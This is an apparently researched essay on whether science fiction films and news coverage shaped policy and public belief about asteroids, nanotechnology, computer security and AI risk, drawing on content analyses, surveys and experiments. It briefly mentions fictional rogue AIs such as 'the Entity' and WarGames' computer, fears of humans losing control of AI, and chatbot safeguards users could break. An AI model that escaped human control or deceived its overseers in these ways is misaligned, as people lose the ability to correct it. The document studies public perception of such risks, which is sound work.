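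Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the last fragment had hit. But when NASA delivered the plan in 1995, with a price of about $60 million, it advised against starting because of pressure on its budget. NASA did act in 1998, the year of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, and the order of events shows how much the films could have contributed:

- Early 1998. Carl Pilcher, the acting head of NASA's solar system programme, decides to increase the agency's interest in asteroids and appoints a panel. NASA's strategic plan already includes the goal of finding 90% of the large ones within ten years.
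- 11 March. An astronomer announces that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. His colleagues rule this out within a day.
- May. *Deep Impact*, in which a comet threatens the Earth, opens in cinemas.
- 21 May. A House subcommittee holds a hearing on asteroids and criticises NASA for spending too little.
- July. *Armageddon* opens. On 14 July, JPL (1998), the NASA laboratory in Pasadena, announces that it will host a new office to coordinate the search.

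Breaking Defense (2013) described the two films and then credited the hearing with doubling the search budget from $1.5 million to $3 million and so leading to the new office. But according to *Asteroids* (1998), a memo on the hearing, Pilcher told the subcommittee that NASA had already doubled the budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published on the day of the hearing, also reported that NASA was already considering such an office after a meeting of researchers in March. The films therefore did not prompt either decision, although NASA officials may have known that the films were coming and expected questions.

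The films may have helped to bring about the hearing. In *Planetary Defense*, France (2000) listed their release among the reasons for it, along with President Clinton's veto of an asteroid mission. The subcommittee's chairman was also angry that NASA had found $50 million for a satellite, proposed by Vice President Gore, that would do little more than send back pictures of the Earth. Chapman thought the false alarm in March had revived Congress's interest. That alarm was a clear case of overclaiming, and astronomers lost some credibility with the press because of it, but the politicians responded by demanding a better search.

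*Armageddon* was at least as silly as the films that Eden blamed for discrediting the singularity. Its asteroid is the size of Texas, astronomers discover it only weeks before impact, and a team of oil drillers blows it up. Chapman considered almost every detail preposterous, but wrote that few people were still unaware of the threat after the two films. Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids* reports that NASA's own planetary defence researchers are rather fond of *Armageddon*, and suggests that the films helped win over some members of Congress. Congressman Anthony Weiner used them to argue, in remarks printed by TerraDaily (2002), that if studios could put $100 million into a summer film, the country could afford to give NASA more.

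The laughter did not stop at once. Martin France, an Air Force officer, subtitled his 2000 essay "Eliminating the Giggle Factor", and the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that year that American astronomers still had trouble overcoming it. Little money followed. A British task force found that NASA was years behind schedule, largely because it had spent only about $2 million a year. Discoveries did speed up, from 40 large asteroids between July 1995 and April 1998 to more than 110 over the next two years or so. France attributed this mainly to LINEAR, an Air Force-funded detector system that began operating before either film opened.

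In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of all near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. The annual search budget stayed below $4 million for years afterwards. According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, it grew because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. No astronauts went, but the search budget reached $40 million in 2014, and by 2022 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence. NASA had still not met the 2020 goal in August 2025, according to *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025).

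The films probably made more people aware of asteroids and gave politicians a convenient example. There is little evidence that they increased funding for the cause, and none that they hurt it.

### Nanotechnology without the assemblers

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting molecules together in chosen positions. An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines make copies, and so on. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

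2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

With enough raw material, the self-replicating machines Drexler described would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. He warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on living things, they might destroy all life, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". His argument resembles Good's because both involve machines making more machines, but the danger Drexler described comes from their number and does not require them to become more intelligent.

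Michael Crichton turned the idea into a thriller, *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. By then "nanotechnology" also meant a much broader field, the study of materials and devices with parts measured in billionths of a metre. Neither the novel nor grey goo scared governments away from this field. Congress passed a law to support the research in 2003, and the market research firm Lux Research expected governments to invest $4.6 billion in nanotechnology in 2004.

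Drexler's own programme did much worse. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that assemblers could not work because the "fingers" they would need to handle atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". It is hard to tell how much his technical objection and his worry about the field's image each influenced other scientists. Anyone applying for public money had a reason to avoid being associated with grey goo, whatever they thought of the chemistry.

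The official reviews took the proposal seriously and judged it on technical grounds. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build self-copying machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They paid far more attention to whether tiny manufactured particles might harm people's health. Drexler himself argued that year that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what his proposed systems would eventually achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could demonstrate parts of the idea experimentally.

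In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie analysed a telephone survey of 1,536 American adults, one of the studies reviewed in Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public*. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, two years after *Prey*. More people expected the benefits to outweigh the risks than expected the reverse. Most felt hopeful rather than worried, but they did not trust business leaders to protect people's health from the risks. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, welcomed the survey in *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) as proof of a "remarkably accurate understanding" of the subject. That was generous, since most respondents had got the factual questions wrong.

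Macoubrie's next study, summarised in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), found that people were concerned about the lack of research into long-term effects on health and the environment, and wanted government and companies to be able to manage the risks. This fits the judgement in *Public Perception* that the apocalyptic scenarios were "simply a sideshow" and not the threat to research funding that some scientists feared. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports that in later polls, the few people who claimed to know about nanotechnology were more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Learning about it may not have made them favourable, because people who like new technology may also read more about it.

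### A president asks about *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, believes he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it came out. A few days later, at a White House meeting, he put down his notes and described the plot at length. The officials tried not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

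In 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and communications. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents this as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It relies on the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, as do the other popular accounts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kaplan was also writing more than thirty years after the meeting.

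Kaplan (2016) gave a plausible account of how the film led to the directive. He reported that Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, who became the directive's main author. The film put the question on the president's agenda, and a specialist who already knew about the problem answered it. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computer networks, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who worried about civil liberties, then got a law passed that overrode the directive.

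*WarGames* also features a frightening AI, a military computer that can't distinguish a simulated war from a real one, but Reagan asked about the hacker. His staff could investigate the danger from hackers within a week, whereas nobody in 1983 could have tested a computer that was trying to win a nuclear war.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched the thriller *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that "if he hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given Biden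 plenty more to worry about.

Within two days, Fortune (2023) had gone further, saying that the Entity "helped inspire" the order and citing the same quotation. But Reed's remark implies that Biden was concerned before he saw the film, and the rest of Boak and O'Brien's report supports this. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. The reporters traced the order's rules on labelling AI-generated content to these fakes. The film opened in July, but Reed had been working on the administration's AI strategy since the spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*.

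The film may have strengthened Biden's concern, but nobody has identified a provision that he added because of it. The episode still fits poorly with the claim that stories about murderous machines make the subject seem ridiculous, since Biden watched one and his staff readily told reporters that it had made him more worried.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

All of these ideas appeared in sensational fiction, so such fiction cannot explain why they fared so differently. Support from an established scientific body explains more of the difference, but not all of it. NASA was already a respected institution in 1993, when it wanted as little as possible to do with asteroids, so its standing cannot explain why its position had changed by 1998. In nanotechnology, the established bodies backed the field but were skeptical of assemblers.

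The cases differ more clearly in whether people who distrusted the advocates could check the danger for themselves. Anyone with a small telescope could see the marks on Jupiter. Latham could find out whether outsiders were able to break into military computers, and Biden could listen to a cloned voice. But nobody could show a sceptic a working assembler. The nearest equivalent was a living cell, and chemists disagreed about whether the comparison was fair.

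NASA turned down the search plan a year after the comet hit Jupiter, so visible evidence did not guarantee action. It seems to have made officials less likely to laugh, while budgets and political rivalries decided how much they spent. Four well-known cases are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds, the idea of an intelligence explosion would probably have met disbelief for decades even without films about it, because Good could offer an argument but no example. The AI systems of the 2020s have given officials something to inspect. But a cloned voice, which shows that AI can help criminals, is little evidence of whether machines will design better machines.

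## What news coverage of AI and the singularity says

The first step of the trivialisation claim is that a sensational version of the idea spreads. Researchers have searched or coded well over a hundred thousand news stories about AI, and their counts can be used to test this. Most of the stories are about products, companies and everyday effects. Until at least 2024, only a small share mentioned human extinction or a loss of control over machines, so the press was much less focused on such dangers than many technologists believe.

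### How researchers measure coverage

These figures come from content analysis, which converts a collection of articles into numbers. Researchers first choose a sample, usually by searching a database for certain words. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles. They then used a language model to remove articles that were not mainly about AI, such as those about Air India, and 8,924 remained.

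The researchers then write a list of questions with exact definitions, such as whether an article mentions a threat to humanity's existence, and coders answer them for every article. To test the definitions, two or more people code the same articles independently. The share of articles on which they agree can be misleading when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose that two coders read 100 articles and each marks 10 as mentioning extinction, but only 5 of those are the same articles. They disagree about 10 articles, so they agree on 90%, mostly because extinction is absent from nearly everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

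alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the coders had placed their marks at random, they would have disagreed about 18.1% of the articles. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45, which indicates poor agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers generally regard values above 0.80 as high.

Content analysis cannot show how articles affect readers. Frightening coverage may cause fear, or editors may print it because readers are already afraid. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, point out that people rarely just adopt a newspaper's view, and that their education, values and experience of a subject affect how they respond. Experiments, which the next section covers, are better suited to measuring effects. Most content analyses also give an article nobody read the same weight as one millions shared.

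### Coverage from 1986 to 2020

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate its mood and mark which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of articles that discussed AI fell when the AI winter of the late 1980s began, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988. Interest in AI in this newspaper therefore rose and fell with the field's fortunes, as the trivialisation claim requires, but the fall did not prevent a much larger rise later.

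The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The fear was still rare, with only 231 mentions in thirty years, and the true number may be lower because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express it. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases.

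The category also combines film plots with serious discussion. Fast and Horvitz defined it as people losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. This matters for Eden's argument because their count cannot show whether film plots or serious discussion was spreading. At least some of the coverage was serious, since a 2009 article they quoted reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

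British coverage was more commercial. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 analysis by Scott Brennen and colleagues of eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Journalists often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and abilities.

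In the United States, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) counted words associated with four common ways of presenting AI in articles from 2012 to 2020. Of the 7.9 million articles searched, 125,567 mentioned AI. Competition, whether between countries or between companies, was the most common framing, with 1,702 occurrences. "Killer robots" was the least common, with 480, or about 0.4% of the AI articles. Its share peaked in 2015, during a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, and had fallen to 0.2% by 2020.

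Even that small figure includes a lot of sober reporting, because the search terms ranged from "threat to humanity" and "existential risk" to "international humanitarian law". But a keyword search misses articles that express the same fear in different words. More than 95% of the AI articles matched none of the four categories, and many of them were financial news.

### How often recent articles mention extinction

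Vicsek and colleagues studied news coverage of AI from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared.

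Just over half of the articles instead described AI's shortcomings, and more expressed disappointment with earlier promises than grand expectations. Some writers advised readers to expect small, gradual improvements. Five months after the period ended, ChatGPT appeared and became the fastest-growing application in history.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. Existential risks, which included extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of those articles, or about 1,180, which is 2.8% of the whole sample. About half of the articles that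 reported harm mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs or deception in elections.

These percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers coded a test set of 1,060 harms and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same harms in a clearly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept the team from downloading nearly three-quarters of the articles it found.

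A small percentage can still amount to many articles. Simon reports in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. If 2.8% of AI stories still mentioned existential risk, that would be 0.28% of all stories, or about one in 360. A website that publishes 200 stories a day would run one roughly every two days. A regular reader would probably see the idea occasionally, but would see far more about new products.

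Existential risk was more prominent in some parts of the coverage. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, analysed 240 British articles from March to December 2023 that had "generative AI" or a similar term in the headline or opening. The two main concerns were misinformation and the threat to humanity. Her sample is small and comes from the first year after ChatGPT's release, so it does not contradict the low share in the worldwide count.

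Political leaning made some difference. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of the harm-reporting articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, against 6.8% in left-leaning ones. In a closer look at American outlets, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that right-leaning coverage of unsafe AI systems concentrated on catastrophe and lost control. Left-leaning coverage concentrated on unreliable products, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily break. Readers on the left therefore had somewhat less chance of encountering the argument about existential risk.

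### *Terminator* and *The Matrix* in the news

People often complain about *Terminator* pictures in AI coverage, but the large studies searched or coded text, so they cannot test this complaint. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that some articles carry a still of a robot from the films. It also reports that many technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage, but neither observation shows how common the pictures are.

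*See Spot save lives*, a study of Twitter posts about Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots, counted 400 mentions of *Terminator* and 1,041 of *Black Mirror*, a television series with an episode about a killer robot of the same shape. Some users mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet to express suspicion of the company's links with the military and with Google, its owner at the time. They were making a political objection, not treating the subject as a joke. But posts about a robot that resembles one on television are a poor guide to newspaper coverage of superintelligence.

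The journalism scholar Luke Goode (2018) wrote in *Life, but not as we know it* that sensational press reports use the name "Skynet" as shorthand for the dangers of advanced AI, while more sober ones use it to deride people who have supposedly fallen for science fiction. The second use is the trivialisation that Eden complained about. Goode did not count how often either use occurs, so his observation shows that such ridicule exists but not that it is typical.

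British journalists covering virtual and augmented reality used frightening films to make products attractive. Graves-Sandriman found in *Fiction references in extended reality news* that journalists cited *The Matrix* more often than any other work of fiction. Its characters are prisoners in a computer simulation, yet *The Sun* invited readers to "Enter the Matrix" in a headline, and journalists presented it as a desirable experience even when they referred to the film itself. Other articles compared headsets to equipment in *Star Trek* or said that science fiction had become fact.

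Graves-Sandriman concluded that this coverage served the commercial interests of technology companies, because it advertised the quality of the fictional technology and left out the warnings in the plot. She added that it could harm the same companies later, when buyers found that real headsets were much worse than the ones in films. Something similar happened to virtual reality in the 1990s. The coverage also shows that an article can mention a dystopian film without sharing its tone. Journalists used *The Matrix*, which Eden blamed for making superintelligence look absurd, to make headsets look exciting.

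### Whether articles mock, endorse or examine the idea

The large counts show whether an article mentions a danger, but not whether its writer takes it seriously. The best evidence of that comes from close reading of smaller samples, and it is mixed.

Vicsek and colleagues found that when "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" did appear in 2021–22, the articles tended to criticise the terms as unrealistic and a source of hype. For example, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two former leaders of Google's ethical AI team, wrote an article in *The Washington Post* urging engineers to build models for particular needs instead of "claiming they're creating über-intelligence", and asking journalists to hold powerful companies to account. Their reason for dismissing such claims was that corporations benefit when the public misunderstands their products.

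Other coverage was more respectful. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such comparisons place AI among accepted dangers, but they don't explain why a machine that designs better machines would be hard to control.

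Some critics in popular media don't just dismiss AI existential risk as science fiction, but argue against it in enough detail for philosophers to analyse. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, reconstructs these arguments and assesses them individually. The arguments may still be wrong.

### Does coverage inflate AI or belittle its risks?

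Many critics think that journalists make AI seem more powerful than it is. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into warnings. On this view, a company benefits in the same way from articles claiming that AI will cure every disease and articles claiming that it will kill everybody. Goode described similar complaints, including a charge of "magical thinking" about new products, but he thought them incomplete. He argued that people need "evocative stories" to take an interest in a difficult technical subject, so even a distorted story can lead them to a serious debate.

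Eden and the four scientists who wrote about *Transcendence* had the opposite worry, that people dismiss a real danger as science fiction. The two sides disagree about whether warnings of superintelligence are a form of advertising. A journalist who gives the warnings little space is doing the job well if they are advertising, but is otherwise ignoring an important argument because of who else benefits from it.

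The counts clearly support the complaint about industry's influence. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. The subject probably explains part of this gap, since a report on a product launch is likely to be positive and to quote the maker. But journalists could resist this influence, as 38% of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*.

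There is less evidence that these sources filled the news with grand predictions. The few extravagant passages in the 2021–22 sample were often only a sentence or two linked to people from the industry. Of the British articles from 2023 that Graves-Sandriman studied, 63.8% contained words such as "revolution", "transform" or "breakthrough". But the category also included claims that AI had "boosted" a voice assistant, which is ordinary sales language with little connection to superintelligence. Magalhães rejected the claim that journalists had systematically hyped AI. He criticised them instead for presenting it as inevitable, which he thought served large technology companies by leaving little room for people who wanted to resist it.

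The counts contradict the complaint that apocalyptic stories dominate. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that news media have largely manufactured public panic about AI by leaping from practical problems to extinction and "killer robots", because fear holds readers' attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Nick Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the 27-country count, on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. His team found existential risk in fewer than 3% of AI articles. The few frightening stories could still dominate what people remember if they attract far more readers than the rest.

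North American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but mostly for reasons other than AI. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. In the same North American outlets, 41% of articles on other subjects were negative.

Piper and Pearman also had language models identify the moral of each AI story. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for how negative each article was. This adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison with other subjects, because a writer's worry about AI may itself make an article negative.

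The charge that the media belittle the idea is the hardest to test. The hostile treatment of "superintelligence" in 2021–22 supports it, but only in a handful of articles. Until 2024, most articles about AI neither mocked the idea nor defended it. Such neglect can keep people from taking a danger seriously, but Eden described a different problem, in which people meet a silly version of the idea and reject it.

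Coverage may have changed since these samples ended. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, and it treated those estimates as a serious question for lawmakers and investors. If its account is right, many of those people had never heard the researchers' warnings before, so they had not been dismissing them.

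## Surveys and experiments on science fiction and belief

To find out what people conclude from films and news stories, researchers have to question them, and they can ask about four different things:

- Fear is the alarm a person feels at the thought of a technology.
- Support is the wish for companies or governments to develop it.
- Judged likelihood is how probable the person thinks it is that the technology will exist, or that a disaster involving it will happen.
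- Taking an argument seriously means examining it before accepting or rejecting it.

A person can fear the idea of transformative AI, think it likely, or take the argument for it seriously without doing the other two. Someone can be terrified by Skynet in the cinema yet think nothing like it will ever exist, and someone else can study Good's argument closely and then reject it. The trivialisation claim is about whether people take the argument seriously. It also implies that people who regard an idea as a mere film plot should think it improbable. Fear is, if anything, evidence against trivialisation, because people are seldom afraid of something they find silly.

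### Mind uploading

The survey most relevant to the claim covered mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (transforming another planet so that people could live there). Neither exists, but both are common in science fiction. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploading both as a happy afterlife for two lovers and as a way to torture a prisoner.

In February 2024 the researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults through the firm Qualtrics, with quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction and how closely they followed science and technology news. Those who watched science fiction at least a few times a month also rated how immersed they felt in it, mentally and emotionally. Everyone then rated how likely people were to develop each technology, from 0 for "very unlikely" to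 3 for "very likely".

Respondents who became more absorbed in science fiction were slightly more inclined to believe that people would develop mind uploading. After adjusting for viewing, news and background, the researchers found that each extra point of absorption, also on a scale from 0 to 3, went with 0.09 of a point more belief. Two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the absorption scale would therefore differ by

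3 × 0.09 = 0.27 points

That is about a quarter of the distance from one answer to the next. The figure for terraforming was larger, at 0.16 per point of absorption. The amount of science fiction people watched had no direct relationship with belief in either technology. Science news had a much stronger relationship with belief, at 0.29 per point for both technologies.

Regular viewers of science fiction did not think such ideas less likely than other people did, as they should have if science fiction made the ideas seem ridiculous. The public as a whole did not treat mind uploading as absurd either, giving its likelihood an average rating of 1.76, just on the likely side of that scale's midpoint. Support was weaker, averaging 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly on the side of opposition. Respondents thought terraforming about as likely as uploading but supported it more, so their likelihood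 ratings did not simply reflect their support.

The small link between absorption and belief does not show that films cause belief. It could also arise if people who already find mind uploading plausible become more absorbed in stories about it. Or a third characteristic, such as enthusiasm for technology, could produce both. Suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 are enthusiasts. Of these, 60% become absorbed in science fiction and 70% believe in mind uploading. Of the other 700, 20% become absorbed and 40% believe. Suppose also that, within each group, absorbed people are no more likely than the rest to believe. Then:

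- 320 people are absorbed, and 182 of them believe, or 57%.
- 680 people are not absorbed, and 308 of them believe, or 45%.

The difference is 12 percentage points, although in this example films have no effect on anyone's beliefs. Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured, such as age or interest in science news. The researchers acknowledged that the influence could run in either direction, though they doubted that many people have opinions about uploading strong enough to determine what they watch. Another weakness of their absorption measure is that it partly reflects how much science fiction people watch, because anyone who seldom watched it received a score of 0, however absorbed they were when they did.

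In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, psychologists Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues studied which traits are linked to people's moral judgements of mind uploading. The work covered 952 people across four studies, according to Kaj_Sotala (2018) in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*. People who valued moral purity or felt sexual disgust easily were more likely to condemn uploading, while science fiction enthusiasts were more likely to approve of it. *The shallow of your smile*, a separate study of 303 people, found a similar link between familiarity with science fiction and acceptance of devices that alter a speaker's voice.

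In a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 people a short science fiction story. A researcher injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his brain cells one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated the morality of his decision from 1 to 7. Those who believed that nothing of a person survives death gave it an average of 4.58, compared with 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife.

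Every participant read the same story, so the study cannot show what effect the story had. It also did not measure whether participants thought uploading would ever be possible, and a reader can condemn a fictional scientist's choice without expecting anyone to face it in reality. Laakasuo's work suggests that science fiction fans are comfortable with strange technologies, perhaps because people who are already comfortable with them become fans. It provides no evidence about whether fans expect those technologies to arrive.

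### The same people six months apart

Surveying the same people twice gives a better idea of whether their media use or their attitudes came first. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, respondents said whether they supported the development of AI, public funding for AI research and a complete ban. The researchers combined the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

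They then compared people who had started with the same level of support. The estimated change in support was 0.02 of a point for each step up in science fiction viewing, too small to distinguish from zero. Support rose by 0.10 of a point for each step up in following technology news.

Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Frequent viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while those who often talked about technology with friends and family became less favourable. But adding these two combinations and a third to the calculation explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's later support.

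In the first round, respondents also said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned a danger, 11% a work of science fiction and 9% a benefit. Only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *Terminator* or Skynet. Heavier viewers of science fiction were more likely to think of a film, but no more likely to think of a danger.

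People who mentioned a danger supported AI less than others did, by about a quarter of a point. Those who mentioned science fiction did not differ from the rest. Most of them seem to have associated AI with a film first, without basing what they wanted done about AI on it. Few people had used an advanced AI system in 2020, so they had less experience to draw on besides films than people do now. The survey had no question about how likely people thought superintelligence was, so its results cannot show whether those who thought of *Terminator* also thought the danger imaginary.

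### "Killer robots"

Experiments can establish causes because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Some of the first experiments on this subject concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In a book quoted by the Estonian think-tank ICDS (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Opponents of a ban similarly accused campaigners who talked about "killer robots" of using film imagery to frighten the public.

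The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether the term "killer robots" turns people against autonomous weapons in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. The survey asked half of them about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons under either description, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

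A reader of the post raised the opposite worry, that "comic-book like language" would make a serious issue easier to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities, and that the label had little effect either way. This is close to a test of the trivialisation claim, but the average would not change if the phrase frightened some people and amused as many others. She also treated opposition to the weapons as a measure of fear, although a soldier might oppose them because they would be unreliable.

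Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later ran another test, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. As they explained in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

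People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. The link between viewing and opposition is another correlation, since people weren't randomly assigned to watch more or less science fiction over their lives. The effect of the reminder comes from the experiment, but an effect in one small subgroup is more likely to be a coincidence than an effect in everyone.

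Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter's earlier survey found that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who had sources of information other than films. A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that Americans' attitudes depended considerably on whether they believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than human-controlled ones, which suggests that they were judging the technology, whatever films they had seen.

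### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing the usual complaint about *Terminator* pictures. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a definition of AI, and chance determined which of four texts followed it:

- No further text.
- A sentence that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems.
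- A sentence that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".
- Both sentences.

Participants were also randomly assigned to one of four picture groups. One group saw no pictures, another saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, and a third saw two friendly-looking robots. The last group saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI in an *Avengers* film. Combining the four texts with the four picture groups gave 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

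The film pictures alone made no clear difference to support for AI, but the text had a slight effect. People who read only the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 on the 0-to-4 scale, while those who read only the warning scored 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from people who had read no extra text.

The pictures had a small effect in combination with the text. Support for AI was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and the Amazon speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw Skynet and Ultron. If the film pictures had made the warning look silly, people who saw both should have been less worried about AI, and so more supportive of it, than people who read the warning without pictures. They were less supportive. With only 120 people in each group, a comparison between any two is imprecise, but this one gives no sign that the pictures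 made the warning look silly.

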